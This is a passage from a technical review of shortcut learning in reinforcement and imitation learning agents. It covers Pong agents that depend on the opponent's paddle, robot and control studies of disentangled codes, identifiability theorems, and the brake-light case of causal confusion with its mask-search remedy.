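Passing this test doesn't prove that an agent is independent of the opponent, either. In the table, the agent with white boxes scored 21 when the opponent was hidden but only 11.25 when it stopped moving. The opponent's position probably still affected this agent whenever the opponent was visible. Stopping the opponent is a better test, because both objects remain visible but their heights are no longer correlated. However, it produces combinations of positions that were rare in training.

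### What importance maps missed

An *importance map* highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For image-based Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This fits good play, since a good player would watch the ball and check where the opponent is in order to aim past it. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not what the agent used it for.

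For example, suppose an agent moves its paddle to a height of

$$0.8\times\text{opponent's height}+0.2\times\text{ball's height}.$$

The ball and the opponent's paddle both affect the action, so a map of their influence would highlight both. If the opponent's paddle is 3 pixels above the ball, the agent's paddle ends up 2.4 pixels too high but still hits the ball because it is 16 pixels tall. If the opponent's paddle has stopped 50 pixels above the ball, the agent's paddle ends up 40 pixels too high and misses. The formula and the influence of each object are the same in both cases, so the map would not reveal the failure.

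Maps can still show which object matters more. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments with custom versions of Pong, some with a second ball. In 100 controlled trials, agents interacted most with the ball that had received the most attention. Attention was therefore useful for predicting behaviour, but this result doesn't show whether an agent in ordinary Pong watches the opponent to aim or to find the ball.

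### Other agents and other games

The shortcut appears with more than one training method. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested image-based agents trained with six different algorithms. They edited the game's memory so that it held the opponent's paddle at its previous height whenever the ball was moving towards the agent.

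| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly. The IMPALA agent's score hardly changed, and its two confidence intervals overlap, so an agent can learn to play Pong from images without depending much on this correlation. IMPALA used a different network from the others, so it is hard to say why its score held steady. It was no more robust in general, since it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 modified games in the main comparison.

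An agent might fail at a harder game without having learned anything wrong, so the researchers mostly chose modifications that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They checked this with human players, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and later played the modified version. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, including Pong, so it is unlikely that the agents did worse because the modified Pong was harder.

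*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. PPO agents trained on the unmodified versions of 15 games again performed worse on most modifications. The paper cautions that some modifications change a game's difficulty or its best strategy, so a lower score is not always evidence of a shortcut.

### Reading and editing decision trees

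When the head is a small decision tree, one can change a variable it uses and observe the effect. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, converted a trained Pong agent into a short program of if-then tests. One of its six tests used the opponent's height, which they replaced with the ball's height without retraining. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and avoided the original agent's drop in performance when the opponent stopped moving.

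Editing only the head is a cleaner comparison than retraining an agent without the opponent, because it fixed the policy without changing the program's inputs. Any disentanglement score for those inputs would therefore have stayed the same.

In both Pong studies, the researchers fitted a tree to a network they had already trained. The tree shows exactly how it plays, but the network may play differently. Marton (2026) found in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that small trees copied from networks often earned much less reward than the networks did. Marton's method avoids copying by training the tree directly.

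One of Marton's examples is DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal square while avoiding lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent learned to reach the goal consistently, but its decision tree contained only simple rules about the squares around it. These rules kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. The agent had not learned how to get around lava or find a goal somewhere else.

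Marton concluded from the tree that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava, which left the agent stuck. After retraining on levels with random layouts, the agent solved the modified levels, and its new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it. Policies without a readable tree failed in the same way, but someone would have had to build the modified levels to discover the problem.

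## Robot and simulated control: whether separate codes help policies generalize

The Pong agents had clean, separate variables and still learned a shortcut. Separate codes are not enough for good generalization, but they might make it more likely. Testing this requires training policies on many encoders that separate the factors to different degrees.

### A robot finger and 240 encoders

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, ran such a test with a robot finger that has three joints and can touch or push a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. Seven factors describe the scene: the angles of the three joints, the cube's position along two axes, its orientation and its colour. The study had three stages:

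1. The researchers trained 240 encoders on simulated images in which the cube had one of eight colours. All were variational autoencoders with ten codes, and half of them also received a weak form of supervision that encourages separate codes.
2. They froze each encoder and trained policies on its codes, using only four of the eight colours. Each head was a small network that received the codes along with the angles and speeds of the joints.
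3. They tested the policies, without further training, under conditions that the policies had never met.

The encoders no longer changed in the second stage, so reward could change only the heads. The researchers trained 20 policies per encoder on a task in which the finger had to reach the cube. They also trained ten policies for each of 96 encoders on a harder task, pushing the cube to a target. They then repeated the training for both tasks with a penalty on the weights in the head's first layer, which brought the total to 11,520 policies.

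The policies were surprisingly robust. When a sphere in one of the training colours replaced the cube, every reaching policy got within 5 cm of it on average. The researchers also picked 50 policies that looked promising and ran them on the real robot with a green or blue cube. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube.

### Adjusting for informativeness

The main question was which encoders led to policies that generalized. The table shows rank correlations with reward for fully trained reaching policies without the weight penalty. The first two columns cover the four colours that the encoder had seen but the policy had not, and the last covers colours new to both.

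| Property of the codes | New to policy | New to policy, adjusted | New to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| MIG | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Modularity | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| Accuracy of a factor predictor | 0.32 | 0.09 | −0.17 |

The factor predictor in the last row is a probe, so its accuracy measures informativeness. Encoders with separate codes also tend to be more informative, which might explain the weak correlations for DCI and MIG. To check this, Träuble and colleagues estimated each encoder's expected reward from the rewards of the five encoders with the most similar predictor accuracy. They subtracted this estimate from the actual reward and correlated the remainder with the disentanglement scores. For example, if an encoder led to 92% success and encoders with similar accuracy led to 90%, the remainder would be two percentage points.

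The positive correlation between disentanglement and reward disappeared after this adjustment. Modularity's negative correlation with reward hardly changed, so by that score, encoders with more separate codes led to slightly worse policies.

If separate codes help the policy by making the factors easier to read, comparing only equally readable encoders hides that benefit. But the correlations were already weak before this adjustment, so any such benefit must have been small.

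Another possible explanation is that the heads did not use the separation. A head that gives every code a little weight will react to a new colour even if colour has its own code. The researchers added the weight penalty so that heads would ignore codes they did not need. The penalty improved generalization overall, but generalization still had no clear link to disentanglement.

A different measurement predicted reward much better. The researchers trained models to predict the environmental factors from images with some of the colours, then tested them on images with other colours, leaving out the error for colour itself. When the test colours were also new to the encoder, the models' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the policies' reward. The correlation came mainly from how accurately they predicted the cube's position and orientation, which a policy needs to reach the cube.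 Training a policy to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computing as this measurement.

Generalization therefore depended on whether the cube's position could still be read from the codes after the change. This is informativeness again, but measured under the conditions the policy will face.

### What the robot tests left out

In this experiment, the intended variable, the cube's position, had no correlate that a policy could use in its place. The simulator picked the cube's colour at random in each training episode, so a policy could not use colour to infer where the cube was. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to repaint the coin without moving it.

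When a policy did worse with a new colour, it was probably because the change disturbed its codes for position or because its head handled unfamiliar codes badly. The study is good evidence about these failures of capability, but it cannot show whether separate codes help a policy rely on the intended variable rather than a correlate.

### A colour that predicts the body

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, added such a correlate to four simulated control tasks. In one, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole. The others involve a walking figure, a finger that spins an object and a one-legged hopper.

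Each task had two versions of the body, A and B, with slightly different lengths or joint positions, and each version required a different policy. In training, body A was blue in 95% of episodes and green in the rest, while body B was green in 95% and blue in the rest. Colour was therefore correlated with body shape (0.71 bits of mutual information), and an agent that used colour to choose how to move would be right in 95% of training episodes. The researchers then tested the agents with the correlation reversed, and again with no correlation.

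A common way to encourage separate codes is to penalize mutual information between them. Here, that would penalize even perfect codes for colour and body shape, because they would share those 0.71 bits.

#### The conditioning set

Dunion and colleagues penalize *conditional* mutual information instead. Write $c_t^n$ for code n at time t, $c_t^{-n}$ for all the other codes at that time and $a_{t-1}$ for the previous action. The goal is

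$$I\big(c_t^n;\,c_t^{-n}\,\big|\,c_{t-1}^n,\,a_{t-1}\big)=0.$$

If we know the code's previous value and the previous action, the other codes should add no information about its current value.

A code's previous value accounts for correlations that come from the past. Suppose one code contains only the pole's length, and length and colour are correlated across episodes. The code's previous value already gives the length, so the colour adds no information.

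The previous action is held fixed because one action can change several factors at once. Pushing the cart moves the cart and also tilts the pole, which links their codes. But holding only the action fixed would create an artificial link. Suppose the head pushes right whenever code 1 or code 2 is positive. Among the moments when it pushed right, a negative code 1 implies a positive code 2, even if the codes are otherwise unrelated. Also holding fixed the previous value of one of the codes blocks this link.

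Strictly, the argument requires the code's whole history and all earlier actions. The researchers used only the latest step because a longer history made the task harder to learn.

The condition also can't separate variables that stay constant during an episode, such as colour and body shape. A code that blends only those two is constant too, so its previous value predicts it perfectly and its conditional mutual information is zero. In theory, the method can still discourage mixing colour with something that changes, such as the pole's angle.

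#### The discriminator and the permuted samples

Calculating conditional mutual information directly is hard with 56 codes, the number in these agents. The method trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to detect it:

1. Take a real sample, consisting of all the codes at one moment, the previous value of code n and the previous action.
2. Find the five samples in the training batch whose previous value and action are most similar.
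3. Make a permuted sample by keeping code n and replacing the other codes with those from one of these neighbours.
4. Train the discriminator to distinguish real samples from permuted ones.
5. Train the encoder to make them indistinguishable, while it also learns from reward.

If code n has no further connection with the other codes, swapping its values between samples makes no difference, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. If code n also carries information about colour, the permuted samples will sometimes combine a "blue" value of code n with "green" values in the other codes, and the discriminator can learn to detect the mismatch.

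The neighbours' histories are similar but not identical, which may let the practical method separate constants that the exact condition would leave blended. Maps of which pixels affected each code did show that some codes focused on the pole's length.

### Returns after the correlation changed

The researchers added their method to SVEA, an existing algorithm that trains on both original and altered images. Returns immediately after the correlation changed were 77% higher than with SVEA alone, averaged over the four tasks and both kinds of change. The cart-and-pole task contributed most of this gain, and without it the average would be about 43%.

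They also compared the method with three others. TED, which they had developed earlier, encourages independent codes. CURL trains the encoder to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image, and DrQ relies on altered images alone. The table shows returns with the correlation reversed, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Cart and pole | Walker | Finger | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
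| SVEA + conditional method | 746 | 794 | 940 | 826 |
| SVEA | 233 | 461 | 634 | 686 |
| SVEA + TED | 577 | 543 | 755 | 624 |
| CURL | 262 | 286 | 386 | 306 |
| DrQ | 201 | 417 | 843 | 532 |

The new method performed best in every task, although SVEA's result for the hopper varied so much between runs that the difference there could be due to chance. The gains overstate how well the method resists changed correlations, because SVEA alone received less reward even before the change. The strong correlation made it hard to learn the right policy for either body.

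The researchers varied parts of the method on the cart-and-pole task:

- Penalizing ordinary mutual information gave worse results in training and after the change, which supports the argument for conditioning.
- Conditioning on the true factors also did worse, probably because this version had to train extra classifiers to predict them.
- Using two or three past steps slowed learning.
- A weaker penalty reduced generalization, while a stronger one made the task harder to learn.
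- When 99% of training episodes had the usual colour, the method generalized less well than at lower percentages, but still much better than SVEA.

The trained agents also did better than SVEA with 216 colours they had never seen, averaging 692 compared with 220. However, running time was 67% longer on average across the experiments.

### Scores in the earlier TED experiment

The 2023 paper reports no disentanglement scores because its authors consider existing ones unsuitable for correlated data. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022), which introduced TED, does report scores. The researchers avoided the correlation problem by choosing factor values at random for the test images. They paired images that shared the value of one factor and measured how often a linear classifier could identify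 that factor from the codes.

Adding TED to an algorithm raised this disentanglement score in all six comparisons. But methods with higher scores did not always generalize better. On the cart-and-pole task, SVEA with TED scored 0.64, lower than CURL (0.92) and DrQ (0.86), but it recovered faster than either when the colours changed.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

Neither paper tests why separate codes seemed useless for the robot finger but useful when colour predicted the body, so any explanation is an inference. The most plausible is that separation matters mainly when a policy could rely on a correlated variable instead of the intended one.

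In the second experiment, an agent that relied on colour would fail in 5% of training episodes, so reward slightly favoured using the body's shape. Separate codes let the head give more weight to shape and less to colour, which it can't easily do if one code blends them. For the robot finger, colour was no use, so the task did not involve a choice between cues.

This would also fit the weaker result at 99%, where only one episode in a hundred favours shape over colour.

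The experiments also differ in that the robot study compared encoders that were already trained, while the other changed how encoders and heads learned together. The extra loss could have helped for reasons that have little to do with separation, and we can't rule this out without disentanglement scores. A cleaner test would repeat the robot study with a colour that usually indicated the cube's position.

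### Training data that can identify the factors

Unlabelled, unordered images alone cannot determine the factors, so training methods that favour separate codes need more information. Researchers have proved that side information, order in time, several tasks or the effects of actions can be enough under certain assumptions.

#### Side information

The theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues requires the factors to be independent given side information u, such as a class label or time index. Each factor's distribution has k parameters that depend on u. For n factors, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u that shift these parameters in nk linearly independent ways. If the coin and the wall had Gaussian positions whose means and variances both changed with u, n and k would both be 2, and the theorem would require at least five values of u.

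Under some smoothness conditions, the factors are then identifiable up to order and elementwise changes. This does not hold when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, because blended codes can fit equally well. In a simulation with five factors and 40 values of u, the method achieved an MCC above 0.95. *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out that the guarantee also assumes infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and training that finds the best fit.

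When factors are correlated, the theorem requires the side information u to account for the entire correlation. If u indicates only whether a CoinRun level is short or long, the positions of the coin and the wall are still correlated within each group, so the theorem doesn't apply.

#### Order in time

Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved two theorems about factors that evolve independently over time. The first, from 2016, covers factors whose distributions change, and its method trains a network to tell which period an observation came from. The second, from 2017, covers factors whose distributions stay the same but whose successive values are related, and its method trains a network to distinguish real sequences from shuffled ones.

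TED adapts the second method to agents. It compares pairs of consecutive observations with pairs from different moments or episodes, using a classifier that examines each code separately. But an agent's experience mixes both kinds of factor: the simulator draws colours from the same distribution throughout training, while the positions that the agent controls change as its behaviour improves. The TED paper by Dunion and colleagues describes a guarantee for this mixture as an open problem and notes that the usual guarantees don't cover correlated factors either.

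#### Several tasks

In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) train one encoder with a separate linear head for each of several prediction tasks. If there are as many tasks as factors and the tasks' true weights are linearly independent, the codes match the factors up to a linear blend. For two factors, the tasks could be predicting "coin plus wall" and "coin minus wall", but not "coin" and "twice the coin".

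A second step can use changing correlations to separate the blended factors if a factor causes the target in one task and results from it in another.

In a test on 80 properties of superconductors, separate training runs produced closely matching codes when there were ten codes, with an MCC of 0.97. The MCC fell to 0.46 with 40 codes, which suggests that the 80 tasks included only 10 to 20 independent ones. An agent with a single reward has only one task. The theorem also requires the factor values to vary in every direction, which they don't if the coin is always at the wall.

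### A theorem about actions

An agent can also learn from what its actions change. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot, a tree and a ball, with a remote control that directly moves only the robot. If one code encoded the robot's position and another encoded the tree's position plus the robot's, using the control would change both codes. A model that explains the images with as few effects as possible would avoid mixing the two positions. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends this idea to more general models.

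The version of the theorem that relies only on actions has the following conditions:

1. Each observation is a smooth function of continuous factors, plus Gaussian noise. The function has a smooth inverse, and there are no more factors than observed numbers.
2. Given the past factors and actions, the current factors are independent of one another. Each has a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, with one adjustable parameter and no redundancy in how that parameter enters.
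3. Every possible sequence of actions has some probability of occurring.
4. With d factors, there are d + 1 combinations of past factors and actions that shift the parameters in d linearly independent ways.
5. The effects of each action vary enough to cover every direction among the factors it affects. For example, an action that moves two factors must not always move them in the same proportion.
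6. The learned model gives exactly the right distribution of observations for every sequence of actions, and it has no more links from actions to factors than the true process has.
7. For each factor, there is a set of actions for which it is the only factor that they all affect.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose action 1 affects factors 1 and 2, action 2 affects factors 1 and 3, and action 3 affects factors 2 and 3. No action affects just one factor, but factor 1 is the only one that actions 1 and 2 both affect. Similarly, actions 1 and 3 share only factor 2, and actions 2 and 3 share only factor 3.

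When all the conditions hold and the factors are Gaussian with fixed variance, the codes match the factors up to order, scale and a constant shift. This result covers the case that Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem excludes, in which only the means change. In Lachapelle and colleagues' tests on artificial data with ten factors, encouraging few links improved MCC and usually helped somewhat even when the data broke some of the assumptions.

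#### Does an agent's experience meet the conditions?

CoinRun violates several of these conditions. No action moves the coin or the wall within the level, so condition 7 fails. An encoder could use one code for the coin's position and another for the agent's position minus the coin's. Moving the agent would change only the second code, so this encoding would need no more links than one with a separate code for each position. Measuring positions relative to the agent doesn't help, because each step then changes the coin's and the wall's positions by the same amount.

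Condition 2 fails from the first frame. With no past factors to explain a correlation, the coin and the wall would have to start in independent positions. The same problem arises with colour and body shape in the control tasks. Condition 1 fails whenever the coin is off the screen.

The third condition may hold in theory, since a policy that samples its actions usually gives each one some probability. But a trained CoinRun agent runs right so consistently that long walks to the left might never appear in its data. As for condition 6, an agent trained only to earn reward does not build a model of its observations, so nothing in its training favors the simplest set of links.

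A broader version of the theorem also uses the factors' influence on one another over time, but it doesn't cover a description of Pong that uses only three heights. The ball's height affects the opponent's paddle, which follows it, and the paddle affects the ball by hitting it. Each also depends on its own past. Every group of causes or effects that includes the opponent's paddle therefore includes the ball too, so these groups don't single out the paddle.

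### The head can still use the wrong code

Even if every condition held, these theorems would identify the factors but not determine which one a policy follows. The head could still act on the wrong factor, as it could with encoder 3, which had perfect codes for both the coin and the wall.

The multi-task method of Chen and colleagues also infers which factors cause each task's target. But this describes how the targets arise, and a separately trained policy may still rely on a by-product.

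In the TED experiments, some agents did worse at first when the colours changed, despite their higher disentanglement scores. Dunion and colleagues suggest that the policies still gave some weight to the codes for colour, even though colour was irrelevant to the task.

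## Imitation learning with a brake light: finding causes by intervention

The agents described so far learned from reward, and giving them separate codes did not determine which variable their policies followed. Separate codes are more useful if someone can hide them one at a time and see how the behaviour changes. The clearest example comes from *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In the simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation.

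*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two driving policies. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well in training, but only the policy with the covered dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the policy that can see it has learned to brake when the light is on.

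Here the intended variable is whatever should make a driver brake, such as a pedestrian in the road, and the brake light is a correlate. De Haan and colleagues call this failure *causal misidentification*, because the policy uses an effect of the expert's action as if it were the cause.

### How the previous action becomes a correlate

The light shows whether the driver braked at the previous time step. Drivers usually brake for many steps in a row, so the previous action predicts the next one well. If the expert switches between braking and driving once every 50 steps, a policy that copies the light will be right 98% of the time, the same rate at which A and B agreed in the constructed example.

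The coin and the wall stayed together until somebody moved the coin, but the brake light stops matching the pedestrian as soon as the policy starts driving, because the light then shows the policy's own actions. A policy that only copied the light would never brake for anyone, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

The problem can occur without a light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed this with six simulated robots. The policies received joint positions but not speeds, so they needed two successive observations to infer how the robot was moving. Those two observations also reveal roughly what the previous action was. In all six tasks, earlier actions predicted the next action more accurately for the imitator than for the expert. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error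 was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

### Better predictions, worse control

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and the other three are Atari games, including Pong. In the "confounded" version of each task, the policy's input also included the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit in the corner of the screen in the games. In the "original" version, the extra number was random noise and the games had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

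All the policies predicted new expert actions almost perfectly. When the policies took control, the original ones approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted unseen expert actions better than the original one (it had a lower validation loss) but earned less reward.

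They point to the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers trained two policies to drive in a realistic video game. One policy also saw the car's recent path.

| Policy | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. It argues that the learner relies on features that predict the expert's actions well but create a feedback loop. It proposes measuring how far the learner's observations drift from the expert's and correcting for this drift directly. It accepts the causal explanation when a hidden variable influences the expert, because even unlimited data would not help in that case.

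The objection is partly right. Each time the expert starts to brake, the recordings contain a step with a pedestrian ahead and the light still off. With enough of these steps, a flexible network could learn to ignore the light, which is consistent with the finding that some confounded policies only needed more demonstrations. But when recordings are limited, someone still has to find out which variable the policy is using.

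### Why recordings may not reveal the causes

De Haan and colleagues tried to find the causes of the expert's actions by analysing recordings from MountainCar, where two of the three variables influence the expert and the third is the previous action. They estimated how many bits each variable carried about the expert's action, first on its own and then given the previous state and action.

| Variable | Bits about the action | Bits once the past is known |
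|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | 0.654 | 0.027 |

On its own, the previous action is more informative than one of the real causes, so adding actions to the kind of table MIG uses would not be enough to identify what the expert responds to.

Holding the past fixed is a standard way to remove such correlations, but here it removes almost everything. The simulator calculates the car's position exactly from the previous state and action. Once those are known, the position adds no information about the expert's action, even though the expert is using it. A test based on these numbers would conclude that the expert responds to nothing. This violates *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent in the data only when the causal graph implies it. (A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.)

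### One network for every mask

De Haan and colleagues instead train policies that see different subsets of the variables, and then test them. A *mask* G has a 1 for each variable that the policy may see and a 0 for each one it may not. With n variables there are $2^n$ masks, too many to train a network for each. They train a single network f for all of them:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

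Here X is the list of variables, and $X\odot G$ multiplies each one by its entry in the mask G, so hidden variables become zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose true value is zero. For each training example, the procedure draws a random mask and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the variables that remain.

The second stage searches for the best mask. If rewards are available, the search can run the policies and compare their returns, the total reward in each episode. It assumes that each variable adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

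$$\text{return}\approx b+w_1G_1+\dots+w_nG_n$$

After every episode, a linear regression updates the weights w. The next mask includes variable i with probability $\sigma(w_i/\tau)$. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and the temperature τ controls how random the masks are. At the end, the search keeps the variables with positive weights.

#### The search on three variables

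Suppose a driving policy receives as input whether a pedestrian is ahead, the car's speed and the state of the brake light. The returns below are invented, and higher values mean better driving.

| Pedestrian | Speed | Light | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

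Suppose the first four episodes use the mask that shows all the variables and the three masks that show one each. Their returns are 30, 60, 20 and 0, and the regression gives weights of 35 for the pedestrian, −5 for speed and −25 for the light. If the search stopped here, it would wrongly hide speed. But with τ = 20, the next mask still includes speed with probability 0.44, so the search continues to test it.

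Once the search has tried all eight masks, the weights are 40, 15 and −30. The search then picks the mask with the highest return, which shows the pedestrian and the speed and hides the light. With only three variables, it is feasible to try every mask without the regression. The 30 codes that de Haan and colleagues used for Pong give over a billion masks, but the regression has only 31 numbers to estimate.

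#### Asking the expert

If running bad policies is acceptable but rewards are not available, the search can question the expert instead:

1. Run a mixture of the masked policies and record the states they reach.
2. Find the states in which the policies disagree most about what to do.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in those states.
4. Score each mask by how well its policy matches the answers, again with a linear regression.

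It might be useful to ask the expert what to do on an empty road with the brake light on. Policies that follow the light would brake and policies that watch for pedestrians would not, so the expert's answer would show which kind matches the expert's behavior. The ordinary recordings may contain very few such states.

### How many episodes and questions it took

The search found the correct mask in both MountainCar and Hopper by running policies, and its rewards approached those of the original policies after tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains an imitator until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

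Asking the expert also led to the correct masks in these two tasks, but it closed only part of the gap in reward. DAgger, the usual method for learning from an expert's corrections, needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

The Atari games first required an encoder, so De Haan and colleagues used a variational autoencoder with a penalty that encourages separate codes. It had 30 codes for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Using the encoder lowered performance somewhat. Intervening by running policies then brought the confounded agents up to the level of original agents with the same kind of encoder in Pong and UpNDown, and improved them in Enduro. Asking the expert did not work in the games, probably because agreement with the expert predicts reward imperfectly.

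### Whether the codes have to be separate

De Haan and colleagues tested whether the search needs disentangled codes by applying a random rotation to MountainCar's three variables, so that each code mixed all three. MountainCar subtracts one point per time step, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Search method | Separate codes | Rotated codes |
|---|---|---|
| Running policies, 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
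| Asking the expert, 20 questions | −140 | −165 |

The rotation loses no information, and R-squared would be 1 for both sets of codes. But if a code equals 0.6 times the position plus 0.8 times the previous action, hiding that code removes some of both, and no mask hides the previous action alone. The designers could use a score such as MIG or D to detect this before they start a search. The evidence comes from one small task, though, and the 8-point difference when running policies is modest.

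Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that disentangled codes are unnecessary. They prove that the function from the causes of the expert's action to the action itself remains well defined even when the observed variables influence one another. They then masked the codes of an ordinary image network in a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one arm to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table during training but not during the test. The masked policy did substantially better than the same kind of policy without masks.

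"Disentangled" has a different meaning in each paper. In the proof, it means the codes are statistically independent given the previous action. The rotation experiment tests whether each code follows a single variable. A pedestrian code and a light code can be strongly correlated and still be easy to mask separately, so the proof does not show that masks work on blended codes. The robot result suggests that partial separation can be enough in practice, at least when the distractions are separate objects.

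In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the mask search got a reward of only 145 on the hopping robot, compared with 293 for plain behavioural cloning and 1,780 for the expert. They attribute this to an encoder that failed to separate the variables. Their own method does not need separate codes. It trains a second network to predict the previous action from the codes and the current action, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. Because the second network already receives the current action, the encoder can keep whatever the two actions share, which the policy needs. This method raised the reward to 1,086, but it works only if the designers already know that the previous action is the correlate.

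### Why correct answers require the correct graph

In an appendix, de Haan and colleagues prove that a learner must find the expert's true causes if it is to predict how the expert would respond to every intervention. Write do(X) for setting the variables by hand, as opposed to observing them. If the learner's predictions satisfy

$$p_{\text{expert}}(A\mid do(X))=p_{\text{learner}}(A\mid do(X))\quad\text{for all } X \text{ and } A,$$

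then the learner's causal graph is the same as the expert's. The proof assumes that both graphs have the same basic form, in which the past influences the current variables and some of these influence the action. It also assumes faithfulness, so that an arrow from a variable to the action always shows up as a dependence.

Setting the variables by hand cuts their links to the past, so the action can depend only on variables with an arrow to it. If the expert and the learner respond identically to every setting, they depend on the same variables and have the same arrows. In the driving example, switching the brake light on by hand never makes the expert brake, so a learner that matches the expert in every setting cannot respond to the light either.

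The condition covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur in the recordings, and twenty questions are too few to check them all. The right graph also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour, since a policy that accelerates towards pedestrians has the same graph as one that brakes for them.

### The expert's causes and the policy's causes

The search looks for the causes of the expert's actions, but the concern about a trained policy is what causes the policy's actions. These causes differ when the policy can see the dashboard. If someone switches on the brake light and changes nothing else, the expert drives on and the policy brakes.

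A mask determines which codes the policy receives. If the variables are encoded separately and the mask hides the brake light's code, the policy cannot act on the light, though it may also not use some of the variables it does receive.

The variables that cause the expert's actions may also differ from the intended ones. In the Pong experiment, the expert was a PPO agent, and the PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested depended heavily on the opponent's paddle. De Haan and colleagues checked their mask by replacing the codes it hid with random values and redrawing the image. The digit changed, while the ball and both paddles stayed in place, so the search had kept the opponent's paddle. If the expert relied on that paddle, an imitator could learn to do the same. Returns from ordinary Pong would not reveal this, and De Haan and colleagues did not run the test with a hidden opponent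 that would.

The causes of a trained policy's actions are usually easier to find, because researchers can test a network on as many inputs as they like. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) does this for two agents in T-shaped mazes. One agent trained only on mazes where the reward was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. The other trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position. The researchers then set the floor and the reward's position independently and recorded which way each agent turned. They found that the first agent had learned to rely on the floor. These interventions change the environment, but researchers can also change the codes inside a network.

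### Learning the variables from interventions

Mask search starts with separate variables. If an agent sees only images, an encoder must first learn these variables, and the one used for the Atari games was not guaranteed to find them. *Causal representation learning* studies when data can identify both the variables and the causal relations between them. Interventions on the environment provide much of the missing information.

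Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, consider interventions that fix one factor at a constant value while the others vary. They assume that the observations are a polynomial function of the factors and that no two settings of the factors look the same. An encoder and a polynomial decoder that together reproduce the observations then recover the factors up to an affine blend. The intervention removes the rest of the ambiguity. Suppose a code equals

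$$c=2\times\text{coin}+3\times\text{wall}+1.$$

In a set of levels where the wall moves but the coin does not, a code that mixes their positions changes. If training requires one code to stay constant on those levels, that code cannot depend on the wall's position, so it must be the coin's position, up to scale and a constant shift. One such set of levels per factor is enough to identify all the factors, and the learner does not need to know which factor each set holds fixed.

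The factors may be correlated, but their combined values must fill a region with some volume. In CoinRun's training levels, the positions of the coin and the wall lie on a line. Levels with the coin fixed in one place add a second line, but two lines do not fill an area. The designers would also need levels in which both positions vary and neither determines the other.

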